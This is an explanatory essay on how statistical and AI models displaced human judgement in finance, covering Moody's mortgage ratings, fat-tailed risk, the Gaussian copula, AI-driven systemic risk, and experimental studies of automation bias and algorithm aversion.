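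Finally, "specialized compartmentalization" means that nobody was responsible for the whole process. Mathematicians built the simulation, analysts set some of the parameters by judgement, and committees decided how much weight to give the output. A member of one senior credit committee said that the committee had never discussed the decline in lending standards.

Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme case of failure, and they did not compare it with an agency that adapted. They also discuss companies such as Polaroid, which failed to adapt for reasons unrelated to credit models. Their study shows convincingly how staff with a sophisticated model could overlook a change in the market, but it can't show whether staff without one would have noticed.

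### Committees that compared deals

Until the end of 2006, Moody's committees rated deals mainly by comparing them with earlier ones. The lead analyst collected summaries of previous pools and wrote a memo recommending a rating. This reasoning by analogy worked while each lender's new loans resembled its old ones, but failed when lending standards fell, because the summaries did not show that borrowers with similar scores were now riskier.

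In July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities issued in 2006, the last year in which its committees relied mainly on comparisons. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, gives the same number and puts their original value at $5.2 billion. Three months later Moody's downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion, according to Omidvar and colleagues. The title of a Moody's notice from October 2007, listed in the archive of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, gives the same value and adds that Moody's was affirming $280 billion of securities in its two highest grades. Omidvar and colleagues also say, citing the commission's report, that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of its AAA mortgage tranches by mid-2008, though this share probably refers to those issued in 2006.

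The committees also looked at model output when they made these comparisons, but that output partly reflected human judgement. Investigators from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed Roger Stein, who had led the group that built the subprime model. They learned that the group first estimated the model's parameters from historical data, and that Moody's then adjusted them until the predicted losses matched the views of its own mortgage analysts. Omidvar and colleagues quote a 2007 email in which Stein worried about "building models that ape analysts' expectations". When the model's output matched a committee's view, this was partly because analysts' views had been built into the model.

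Rating committees also departed from the model's output. In 2007 one committee set the cushion for a Citigroup deal below the model's output, and Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches less than a year later. The override made the rating less cautious, though this is only one case.

The agencies had also publicly warned of the danger. Standard & Poor's published a report in September 2005 called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?", according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told a House committee that his company had been warning of rising risks since July 2003. He later told the Senate, in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, that it was not clear how badly the 2006 loans were likely to perform until the figures for the second quarter of 2007 came in.

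Some people at the rating agencies published an account of what was going wrong while the high ratings stayed in place. This is a problem for the view that models displaced narrative, because the agencies had the narrative but did not act on it enough.

### Fees and incentives

The reason may have been money, since issuers paid for their ratings and could take their business to another agency. In the week of 5 to 11 July 2007, Moody's issued about 675 new ratings for mortgage securities, nearly double its weekly average over the previous month. Its first mass downgrade came on 10 July. The Senate report says the timing raises serious questions about whether the agencies rushed ratings through to avoid losing revenue. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that fees influenced the ratings.

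Lending provides better evidence about incentives. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studies a controlled experiment at a large American bank in which loan officers looked for new borrowers. The bank's credit standards stayed the same, but it gave more weight to hard information and approved many applications it would previously have rejected. Officers made more and larger loans, and more borrowers defaulted. Changing what the officers did was enough to reduce the bank's use of soft information.

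The majority report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed people rather than "computer models gone haywire". But it said that financial leaders had failed to question and understand the risks, which is close to what critics of models say. Only the six Democratic appointees voted for the report (R Street Institute, 2018). Three Republican appointees concluded that many causes had interacted, and another member wrote his own dissent.

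### Older crises and falling house prices

In *Hayek contra Chicago*, his review of Bhidé's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that models are needed to explain a financial crisis. He points out that the crises of 1893, 1907 and 1929 happened before anyone had quantitative risk models. He blames leverage, meaning that banks invested mostly borrowed money. A bank with $5 of its own money behind every $100 of loans fails if it loses 5 percent of them, however carefully its officers interviewed the borrowers.

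Shalizi is right that crises do not require models, but this doesn't show that models had no part in this one. They could also have contributed to the leverage he blames. Rajan and colleagues note that the Basel II international banking rules let default models help determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. If a model underestimates defaults, a bank that follows the rules may hold too little capital.

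Gerardi and Willen offer a different explanation, based on how likely market participants thought a fall in house prices was. They find that participants should have understood from the data they had that a large fall would sharply increase foreclosures. An earlier version of this work, as summarised by Rajan and colleagues, found from analysts' reports that participants considered a fall in prices unlikely.

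Suppose an analyst expects a pool of mortgages to lose 4 percent of its value if house prices keep rising and 20 percent if they fall. If he thinks a fall has a 5 percent chance, his expected loss is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.8 percent. If he thinks the chance is 50 percent, it is 12 percent. Past loans can help him estimate the loss in each case, but they are much less useful for estimating the chance of a national fall, because there had not been one in recent history. For that he has to rely largely on his own opinion.

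Some analysts worked out what falling house prices would do and then decided that prices probably would not fall, which counts against the claim that models kept people from considering what the models left out. Interviews would not have helped much, because a borrower can tell a loan officer about his job but knows little about national house prices.

Gerardi and Willen conclude that weaker lending standards alone cannot explain the rise in foreclosures. Rajan and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since adding house prices to their refitted model removed about 60 percent of its error for loans issued in 2006. But borrowers failed to repay earlier loans while prices were still rising, so the errors on those loans need another explanation. The loss of soft information is a good candidate.

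### What kind of displacement this was

For lenders, the evidence best supports the view that models crowded out human judgement. Somebody still had to approve each loan, but the facts investors could check explained more and more of the interest rate, and the pattern of defaults suggests that lenders had stopped looking for anything else. The main cause was probably the sale of the loans. A study by Keys and colleagues, cited by Rajan and colleagues, compared groups of loans with similar recorded risks and found more defaults in the group that lenders were more likely to sell. Lenders could use the same kinds of recorded information for both groups, so the availability of a score does not explain the difference.

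The evidence about Moody's is weaker. Its staff did not think they needed the results of checks on loan files. This looks like crowding out, but Omidvar and colleagues do not show that staff had asked for such results before they had M3. The committees still voted, so substitution was not complete. Nobody tested whether analysts had become worse at judging loans without a model, so the case is not evidence for or against erosion.

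What a regulator should do depends on why lenders stopped interviewing borrowers. If they stopped because they sold their loans, banning credit scores would not make interviews profitable, but making lenders bear a large enough share of the losses might, even if they kept using the same scores.

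## Whether people notice rare events that models miss

American house prices fell much further than Moody's simulations had led its staff to expect, but most people who studied the mortgage market did not expect the fall either. The simulations' failure is therefore evidence against replacing human judgement with models only if people working without a model would have predicted the fall or coped better with it.

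Models may miss rare events because the data contain few examples or none, or because a designer assumes that extreme outcomes are much rarer than they are. They may also miss them when many firms rely on similar models, because the firms' behaviour can then change the market that the models describe.

### How often a very bad day comes

A risk manager often starts with a portfolio's standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how far daily results typically stray from their average. To estimate the chance of a disaster from sigma, she has to assume a shape for the distribution of results. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails, so extreme results are very rare. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has fat tails, and researchers often find tails about this fat in share prices.

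The table shows how often each distribution would produce a fall of a given size if both had the same variance. The figures for the normal distribution come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008).

| Daily fall of at least | Normal distribution | t distribution, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | Once in 44 days | Once in 49 days |
| 3 standard deviations | Once in 741 days | Once in 144 days |
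| 4 standard deviations | Once in 31,560 days | Once in 324 days |
| 5 standard deviations | Once in 3.5 million days | Once in 620 days |

With 250 trading days in a year, the average wait for a five-sigma fall is about 14,000 years (3.5 million days) under the thin-tailed curve and two and a half years (620 days) under the fat-tailed one. The two curves give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary bad days. Even if the tails are fat, a year has a two-in-three chance of passing without a five-sigma fall, so a manager can use the wrong curve for some time without finding out.

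Investors who pick shares that have looked safe make the problem worse, because some shares look calm only by luck. According to a calculation in *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010), when risk is measured from 60 months of returns, the calmest-looking 1 percent of shares will appear to have only about 76 percent of their true standard deviation. In actual market data, shares that had been calm for five years tended to become more volatile over the next five.

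### Value at risk

Value at risk, a measure that J.P. Morgan popularised in the 1990s, turns a distribution into a single number. If a portfolio has a one-day value at risk of $2.3 million at the 99 percent level, its owner should lose more than that on only one day in 100.

Suppose the portfolio's daily standard deviation is $1 million. Its 99 percent value at risk is similar under the two distributions, at $2.3 million for the normal and $2.6 million for the fat-tailed one. But the average loss on the worst 1 percent of days is $2.7 million for the normal distribution and $4.0 million for the fat-tailed one. A trader can also hide a danger from value at risk completely by selling insurance against something that happens one day in 200, because the loss falls beyond the 99 percent line. International bank standards have moved towards using the average loss beyond the line, which includes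 such losses, but banks still have to estimate it from very few bad days.

### The Gaussian copula

Anyone who values a pool of mortgages needs to know how likely it is that many borrowers will default together. A copula is a formula that combines separate probabilities, such as each borrower's chance of default, into one joint distribution. In 2000, David Li proposed using the Gaussian, or normal, copula for credit, and banks and rating agencies adopted it.

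In its simplest form, the method gives every loan a hidden score from a normal distribution, and a loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off. Part of each score is common to all the loans and stands for the state of the economy. A single correlation number determines the size of that part.

Suppose that in one year out of 50, a slump makes 40 percent of the loans in a large pool default, and that in other years about 4.3 percent do. The average default rate is then 5 percent a year, and any two loans have a 0.5 percent chance of both defaulting in the same year. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.19 matches both figures, but it implies that 30 percent or more of the pool will default only about once in 300 years instead of once in 50.

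The correlation is misleading because it combines calm years, when defaults are unrelated, with slumps, when they cluster. An analyst with data only from calm years would estimate a correlation of zero.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics, started 1998 with roughly $25 of debt for every dollar of its own. It bet mostly that gaps between the prices of similar securities would close. When Russia defaulted that August, investors rushed into the safest bonds and the gaps widened. The fund lost more than $4 billion in a few months, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for a group of banks to rescue it.

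Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), recalls hearing two partners call the loss a "10 sigma" event, as if this excused them. He replies that when a ruler gives an absurd reading for a table, we learn about the ruler. The chance of a ten-sigma loss is about 1 in 10²³ under the normal distribution and 1 in 4,800 under the t distribution above. Someone who had given fat tails only a one-in-a-million chance should, after such a loss, consider them more than ten trillion times as likely as thin ones. This assumes that these two distributions are the only candidates and that the fund had measured its sigma correctly.

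Taleb adds that the fund had many imitators, including at least sixty people with finance doctorates who failed with similar trades and the same methods of risk management. When traders who hold the same positions all have to sell, their sales lower prices and deepen one another's losses. A distribution estimated before the trade became popular does not reflect this effect.

### August 2007

In August 2007, after one of Goldman Sachs's hedge funds had lost 27 percent of its value since January, the bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said his staff were seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues calculated that under a normal distribution even one such day would be expected only about once every 10¹³⁵ years, and raised the possibility that the fund's managers were incompetent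 rather than unlucky.

They dismissed fat tails as an excuse, saying that even moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference, and invited anyone who disagreed to do the sums. Under the t distribution used above, a 25-sigma fall happens about once in 74,000 trading days, or 300 years, so fat tails do make a large practical difference. But they don't make Viniar's account plausible. If trading days were independent, the chance of two such falls on a given pair of consecutive days would be about one in 5 billion, so his models' estimate of sigma had probably stopped describing the market.

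*WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of physics-style modelling in finance, examines a trading strategy of the kind that suffered that month. The strategy lost about 25 percent in three days, a seven-sigma event by the previous year's figures. The paper concludes that a longer history of share prices would have helped little, because markets change.

### Why AI suits routine risk control

The change in August 2007 came partly from the models' users. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, describe how different funds' algorithms sold at the same time, which pushed prices down and led to more selling. They call this endogenous risk, meaning risk that people create by reacting to the market and to one another. Exogenous risk is not affected by what the people measuring it do.

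They expect AI to be good at handling exogenous risk. Checking for fraud or limiting the daily loss on a position has clear objectives, thousands of similar cases and mistakes that soon come to light. A systemic crisis, which threatens the whole financial system, has none of these advantages. A typical OECD country has one about every 43 years, so even a century of perfect records would contain only two or three, each with different causes. When regulators act on a pattern in old data, banks also change their behaviour, as the Lucas critique predicts.

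The size of a financial loss is a poor predictor of the damage it does to the wider economy. Share prices fell by about 23 percent on one day in October 1987 with almost no effect on the wider economy. Daníelsson and colleagues calculate that even if half of all American subprime mortgages had defaulted and lenders had recovered half the money, the loss would have been under $300 billion. The actual subprime losses did so much damage because they exposed connections between firms that nobody had noticed.

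Better models could make this worse. If they lead every bank to see risk the same way, the banks will all buy the same assets in good times, then all be surprised and sell at the same time. Daníelsson and colleagues concede that people can't foresee such events either, but once one begins, people can change their objectives, draw on history and argue with each other.

Part of the argument is dated because it concerns systems that pursue a precise objective set in advance, while a language model can work from an instruction as vague as "keep the system safe". But a language model still has few crises to learn from. The human advantage also depends on having time to respond. *AI financial crises*, a later VoxEU column by two of the same researchers, warns that stress which once took days or weeks to unfold can now do so in minutes or hours.

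### What financial authorities concluded in 2025 and 2026

Central banks have so far mainly monitored the risk of firms relying on similar models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised concerns about AI, including its use in banks' core decisions and in trading. According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*, the Bank thought firms using similar models and data could take similar positions, though more personalised strategies could reduce herding. A year later its deputy governor, Breeden (2026), told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

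The evidence on herding comes mostly from theory and simulation. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) calls the earlier literature "largely descriptive" and proposes a mechanism in which shared training leads models to make the same errors without any intention to coordinate. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a population of AI agents built on one foundation model. In their model, keeping the agents apart can limit how far a fault spreads, but reducing the minimum level of systemic risk requires preventing the fault or removing the shared exposure.

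In May 2026 the European Central Bank published simulations in which AI agents decided whether to withdraw money from an investment fund. Some agents used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and others were language models. Every Q-learning agent withdrew even when the fund's investments were sound. The language models never withdrew in that case, but were unpredictable when the investments were middling. Whether agents that share a technology all withdraw together therefore depends on which technology they use. The experiment used a simplified game, so it can't show how often a real fund would face a run.

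By late 2026 officials were at least as worried about hacking and about failures at common suppliers. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a disorderly market correction and of the risks of frontier AI. He called cyber risk from such AI the "most immediate concern", according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, and told firms to prepare for disruption at many institutions at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, whether alone or in groups. A bank's credit model has no input for an attack on the company that hosts it, and such an attack may also disable the computers that loan officers need to overrule the model.

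### Zillow's houses

A pricing model can also fail because of who accepts the offers based on it. Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 at prices based largely on its own valuation model, planning to resell them quickly. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were much harder to forecast than the company had expected.

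Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 similar houses, each worth $300,000. The model values half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, so its average is right. If only the owners with high offers accept, Zillow overpays by $20,000 on every house it buys. Owners can judge which offers are too high because they know about problems the model misses, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour. If the whole market grows faster or slower than expected, that adds an error to every valuation at once. Opendoor, a rival that also used pricing models, stayed in business, so relying on a model can't be the whole explanation.

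### How people treat events they have seldom seen

People who learn from experience, like models, have few examples of rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. Of the students who read a description of the odds, 64 percent chose it. Of those who instead learned by sampling outcomes from each option for as long as they liked, only 28 percent did.

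A typical student sampled about 15 outcomes, or seven or eight from each option. A student who drew seven times from the option with the large loss had a 48 percent chance of never seeing it. So some of the students were reasoning sensibly from samples that happened not to include the loss. Later researchers have found that the difference between the groups shrinks when everyone sees a representative sample.

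A banker's career is also a small sample. If a crisis comes in one year out of 43 and years are independent, a banker has a 62 percent chance of working for 20 years without seeing one. After a crisis, people can make the opposite error, since they often give too much weight to a rare event once somebody has described it. The narrative fallacy also makes the last disaster look more predictable than it was.

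### The record of forecasters

Professional forecasters have done badly at predicting downturns. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) studied 153 recessions in 63 countries and found that the average private forecast had pointed to a recession by April of the year before in only five cases. These economists used models as well as judgement, so the result is evidence against the two combined. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which followed 284 experts for many years, found that they did little better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

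Tetlock and his colleagues later identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy further. But the tournament questions were mostly about whether something would happen within a year or so, and the results are little evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of many unlikely events a 2 percent chance, and another calls them all impossible. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened. With that measure, it would take about 800 independent questions to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence, although a bank that relied on the second would have no protection against any of these events.

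Occasionally an unlikely event tests people's forecasts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems did so in July 2025. A single surprise doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

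In October 2025, superforecasters still led the best language model on ForecastBench, a running comparison of forecasts by people and models, but their lead was shrinking, and companies have released much stronger models since. Most of the benchmark's questions concern fairly ordinary events, so a model or a superforecaster could score well overall and still be very bad at recognising a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

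### Where a person can help

A person plausibly helps when the unusual fact already exists and somebody can find it, as with the roadworks outside the bakery or falsified incomes on mortgage forms. She can also notice that a system is fragile without knowing what will break it. Long-Term Capital Management's heavy debts, for example, left it little room for losses, whether or not anyone expected Russia to default. And if events move slowly enough, she can change the plan after the first surprise.

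Neither people nor models can do much to predict an event that has no visible warning signs. For example, the offices near a bakery might close next spring because of a decision that nobody has made yet. Having more people with different sources of information might shorten the delay before somebody notices, but not if they all read the same forecasts.

AI trading agents could create more situations in which people are no help. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that these agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable to understand or anticipate the agents. He recommends separate markets where human traders could carry on if the automated markets failed. The argument is theoretical, but this fallback would be useful even if he overestimates how hard the agents will be to understand.

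### Preparing without a forecast

One remedy is to describe a disaster as a story and work out its effects. A bank might suppose that a city's largest employer leaves, then trace the effects through shops, house prices and loan repayments. People give more weight to a rare event when somebody has described it, so a story can make up for their never having seen one. But before 2008 some analysts described a fall in house prices and then decided it was unlikely. A stress test works better because a regulator requires the bank to hold enough capital to survive the scenario, however unlikely the bank thinks it is.

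A stress-test scenario can help banks prepare for a crisis without predicting its cause. The Federal Reserve's scenarios for early 2020 did not include a pandemic, but in the harshest, unemployment rose to 10 percent. Actual unemployment reached almost 15 percent in April. The banks survived, but government spending helped a great deal, so it is hard to say how much the stress tests contributed.

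Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, argued for simple rules in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a speech written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations of motion. Among about 100 large banks, capital as a share of total assets predicted which would fail in the crisis better than a ratio that weighted each asset by its estimated risk. This resembles Dawes's finding about equal weights, and for a similar reason, since complicated rules need more data than anyone has about crises. But Haldane and Madouros had only one crisis to test it on. A rule that requires the same capital for a subprime loan as for a government bond also gives banks a reason to hold the riskier asset.

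Simple rules can also act faster than a committee. Breeden has discussed circuit breakers and kill switches that would halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and stability* proposes emergency lending that starts automatically. In both cases people use their judgement in advance, when they set the trigger, and they may set it wrongly.

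A margin of safety protects against surprises that nobody has described, but a larger margin rules out more borrowers. If the baker owes $50,000 a year, the SBA's minimum ratio of 1.10 requires a cash flow of $55,000, which could fall by 9 percent before she missed a payment. A bank that insisted on 1.25 would require $62,500, which could fall by 20 percent. That bank would refuse the baker, because she expects to earn exactly $55,000.

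In 2009 Emanuel Derman and Paul Wilmott, two longtime financial modellers, published a manifesto with an oath for their profession. Modellers would promise to remember that the world does not obey their equations, to state their assumptions, and not to give users false comfort about accuracy. If they had kept this oath, there would have been fewer remarks about 25-sigma events, but it would have done less to lower the mortgage ratings, which stayed high despite Moody's own public warnings.

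## Whether people defer to automated outputs

A loan officer who sees a score of 50 will find out about the roadworks only if she doubts the score enough to ask. Rules that require a person to review automated decisions assume that reviewers will have such doubts. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people do, in studies of students, doctors, military cadets and office staff. Some participants accepted machine errors they could easily have caught, and others ignored a machine that was better at the task than they were.

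### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias, or following an automated output instead of checking for oneself, can produce two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the officer refuses a sound bakery because its score is low. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when the officer approves a firm with a high score and overlooks a letter in its file from a departing customer.

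In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people miss events that an automated aid fails to flag, and whether they follow the aid when it is wrong. Eighty students flew a simulated plane, some with a computer aid that prompted them when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not always right. When the aid failed to prompt, students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events, while students without it missed 3 percent. When the aid gave a prompt that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The error rates with the aid are very high, but the students had little at stake. In a follow-up, students who expected to justify their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds.

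People watching an automated system do not always step in when it fails. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that in an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road. The published study, by Trent Victor and colleagues, found that these drivers were looking at the object. They apparently expected the car to deal with it.

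Most later research concerns errors of commission, which are easier to measure. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012 and recommended counting how often people change a correct first answer to match wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues report in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) that this happened in 6 to 11 percent of cases in the medical studies the review covered. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. This is a relative increase, so if 20 doctors in 100 would make the mistake without advice, about 25 would make it after wrong advice.

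### One officer, three error rates

Studies of automation bias often report rates that are not comparable. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 files with a score on screen, and the score is wrong on ten of them. Alone, she would have decided eight of those ten correctly, but she follows the score on four of the eight. A researcher could report that automation bias affected 4 percent of all her decisions, 40 percent of the files with a wrong score, or 50 percent of the files with a wrong score that she would have decided correctly alone.

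A bank that wants to know how many decisions went wrong needs the 4 percent figure. The 50 percent figure is a better measure of how easily the score misleads the officer, because it leaves out the files on which the score could not have misled her. If the bank buys a better model that is wrong on only five files in 100, the 4 percent figure will probably fall by half even if she checks no more than before.

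When the answer is a number, researchers often measure deference by the weight of advice. This is the distance a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If a loan officer first puts a borrower's chance of default at 10 percent, a model estimates 20 percent and she settles on 14, the weight is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4. In research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30 percent of the way, although moving halfway is usually reasonable if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate. A fairly high weight is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

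### Doctors reading images

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI system's predictions on screen. For half the images in each round they had only ten seconds. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because one method of sequencing tumour DNA needs at least that share of tumour cells.

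In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved across the 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so automation bias affected about 7 percent of all assisted estimates. By this test the AI did slightly more harm than good. But it also reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

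The 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those on which the AI was right, so it probably understates how easily the experts were misled when the AI was wrong. It may also overstate the AI's influence, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. The clinicians in Goldberg's study were inconsistent with no machine involved, so some of the pathologists might have crossed the line after two weeks anyway.

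On average, experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction. With the ten-second limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The limit did not lead experts to abandon more correct answers, but when they did abandon one, their final estimate was further from the truth. More experienced people relied on the AI less. People felt more confident with the AI than without it, and felt surest of the estimates on which they had relied on it more, so their confidence did little to protect them against bad advice.

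Wrong suggestions seem to have misled radiologists in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even though the task was very close to their daily work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews this experiment and 34 others, with 19,774 participants in total. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The gap between the two figures combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so the harm alone was probably smaller.

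Experience protected these radiologists from errors of commission but not from errors of omission, which all groups made in similar numbers. Romeo and Conti also describe a study by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to notice a target that the AI had missed than to reject a false alarm. This is plausible because a false alarm gives people a particular place to check, whereas finding a missed target means searching the whole image.

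### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from an earlier survey in nine countries. The people from the survey were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Everyone had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using a guide to three features such as the shape of the tail. They then received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

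| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to match wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to match wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. This may be partly because they were better at the task. There were only two possible answers, so a practice score of 52 percent is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to stick to a first answer. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and West Point selects its students as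 well as training them, so the study can't show that training made the difference.

The figures for rejecting right advice are probably too high. Advice was right in about half the rounds, so rejecting right advice in 44 percent of all rounds would mean rejecting it nearly nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people whose first answer was already right. If the cadets were right first time as often as they were during practice, they rejected a useful correction roughly half the time. On this rough estimate, they were still much more likely to reject good advice than to be misled by bad advice.

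The cadets and the public both switched only slightly more often when the advice came from an AI system than when it came from a human analyst, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice whether it comes from a person or a machine. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested, while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested sources.

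### Admissions officers

Participants in laboratory experiments know that nobody will die, lose a loan or miss a university place because of their answers. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, instead studied real decisions on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that scored applicants from 1 to 10 to predict whether the university would admit them. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

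If the officers deferred to the score, they should have admitted applicants more often when chance gave those applicants the higher of their two scores. The admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher in those cases, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If the officers deferred strongly, the effect should also have grown steadily with the gap between the two scores, but it did not.

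Lee and colleagues say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4 percent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a one-point effect, which the study cannot exclude, would mean that the higher score raised an applicant's chances by a quarter. Still, the officers clearly did not follow the score mechanically.

The university had presented the score as a rough signal to help officers allocate their attention, without recommending a decision or setting a cut-off. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it but gave little weight to a difference of a point or two. A bank that shows an officer the word "refuse" gives her a much more definite signal.

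### Cognitive surrender

A person can let a chatbot do the reasoning as well as supply the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberate thought. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a particular task but keeps reasoning. For example, an officer might have a program add up the baker's debts and then think about what the total means.

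Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the experimenters had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when it was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong.

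In another of the experiments, paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy. This is troubling because participants could have checked most answers with simple arithmetic. In the original puzzle, for example, a ball at 10 cents and a bat at $1.10 would cost $1.20.

The results show that people followed wrong advice, but not that they always surrendered their own reasoning. Someone who cannot solve a puzzle and accepts a plausible answer has given up very little reasoning of her own. The puzzles are also designed to have a tempting wrong answer, so an assistant that gives it confirms what many people already think. A similar case in lending might be a chatbot telling a loan officer that a shabby bakery with falling income is a bad risk.

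### People who reject good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite problem, means rejecting a model's advice even where it is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015. In one task, participants could stake a bonus on either a person's or a statistical model's forecasts of how well business students would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the person. They had seen it make mistakes, and they were less forgiving of a model's mistakes than of a person's.

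Rejecting a correct automated output can have consequences as bad as those of automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification.

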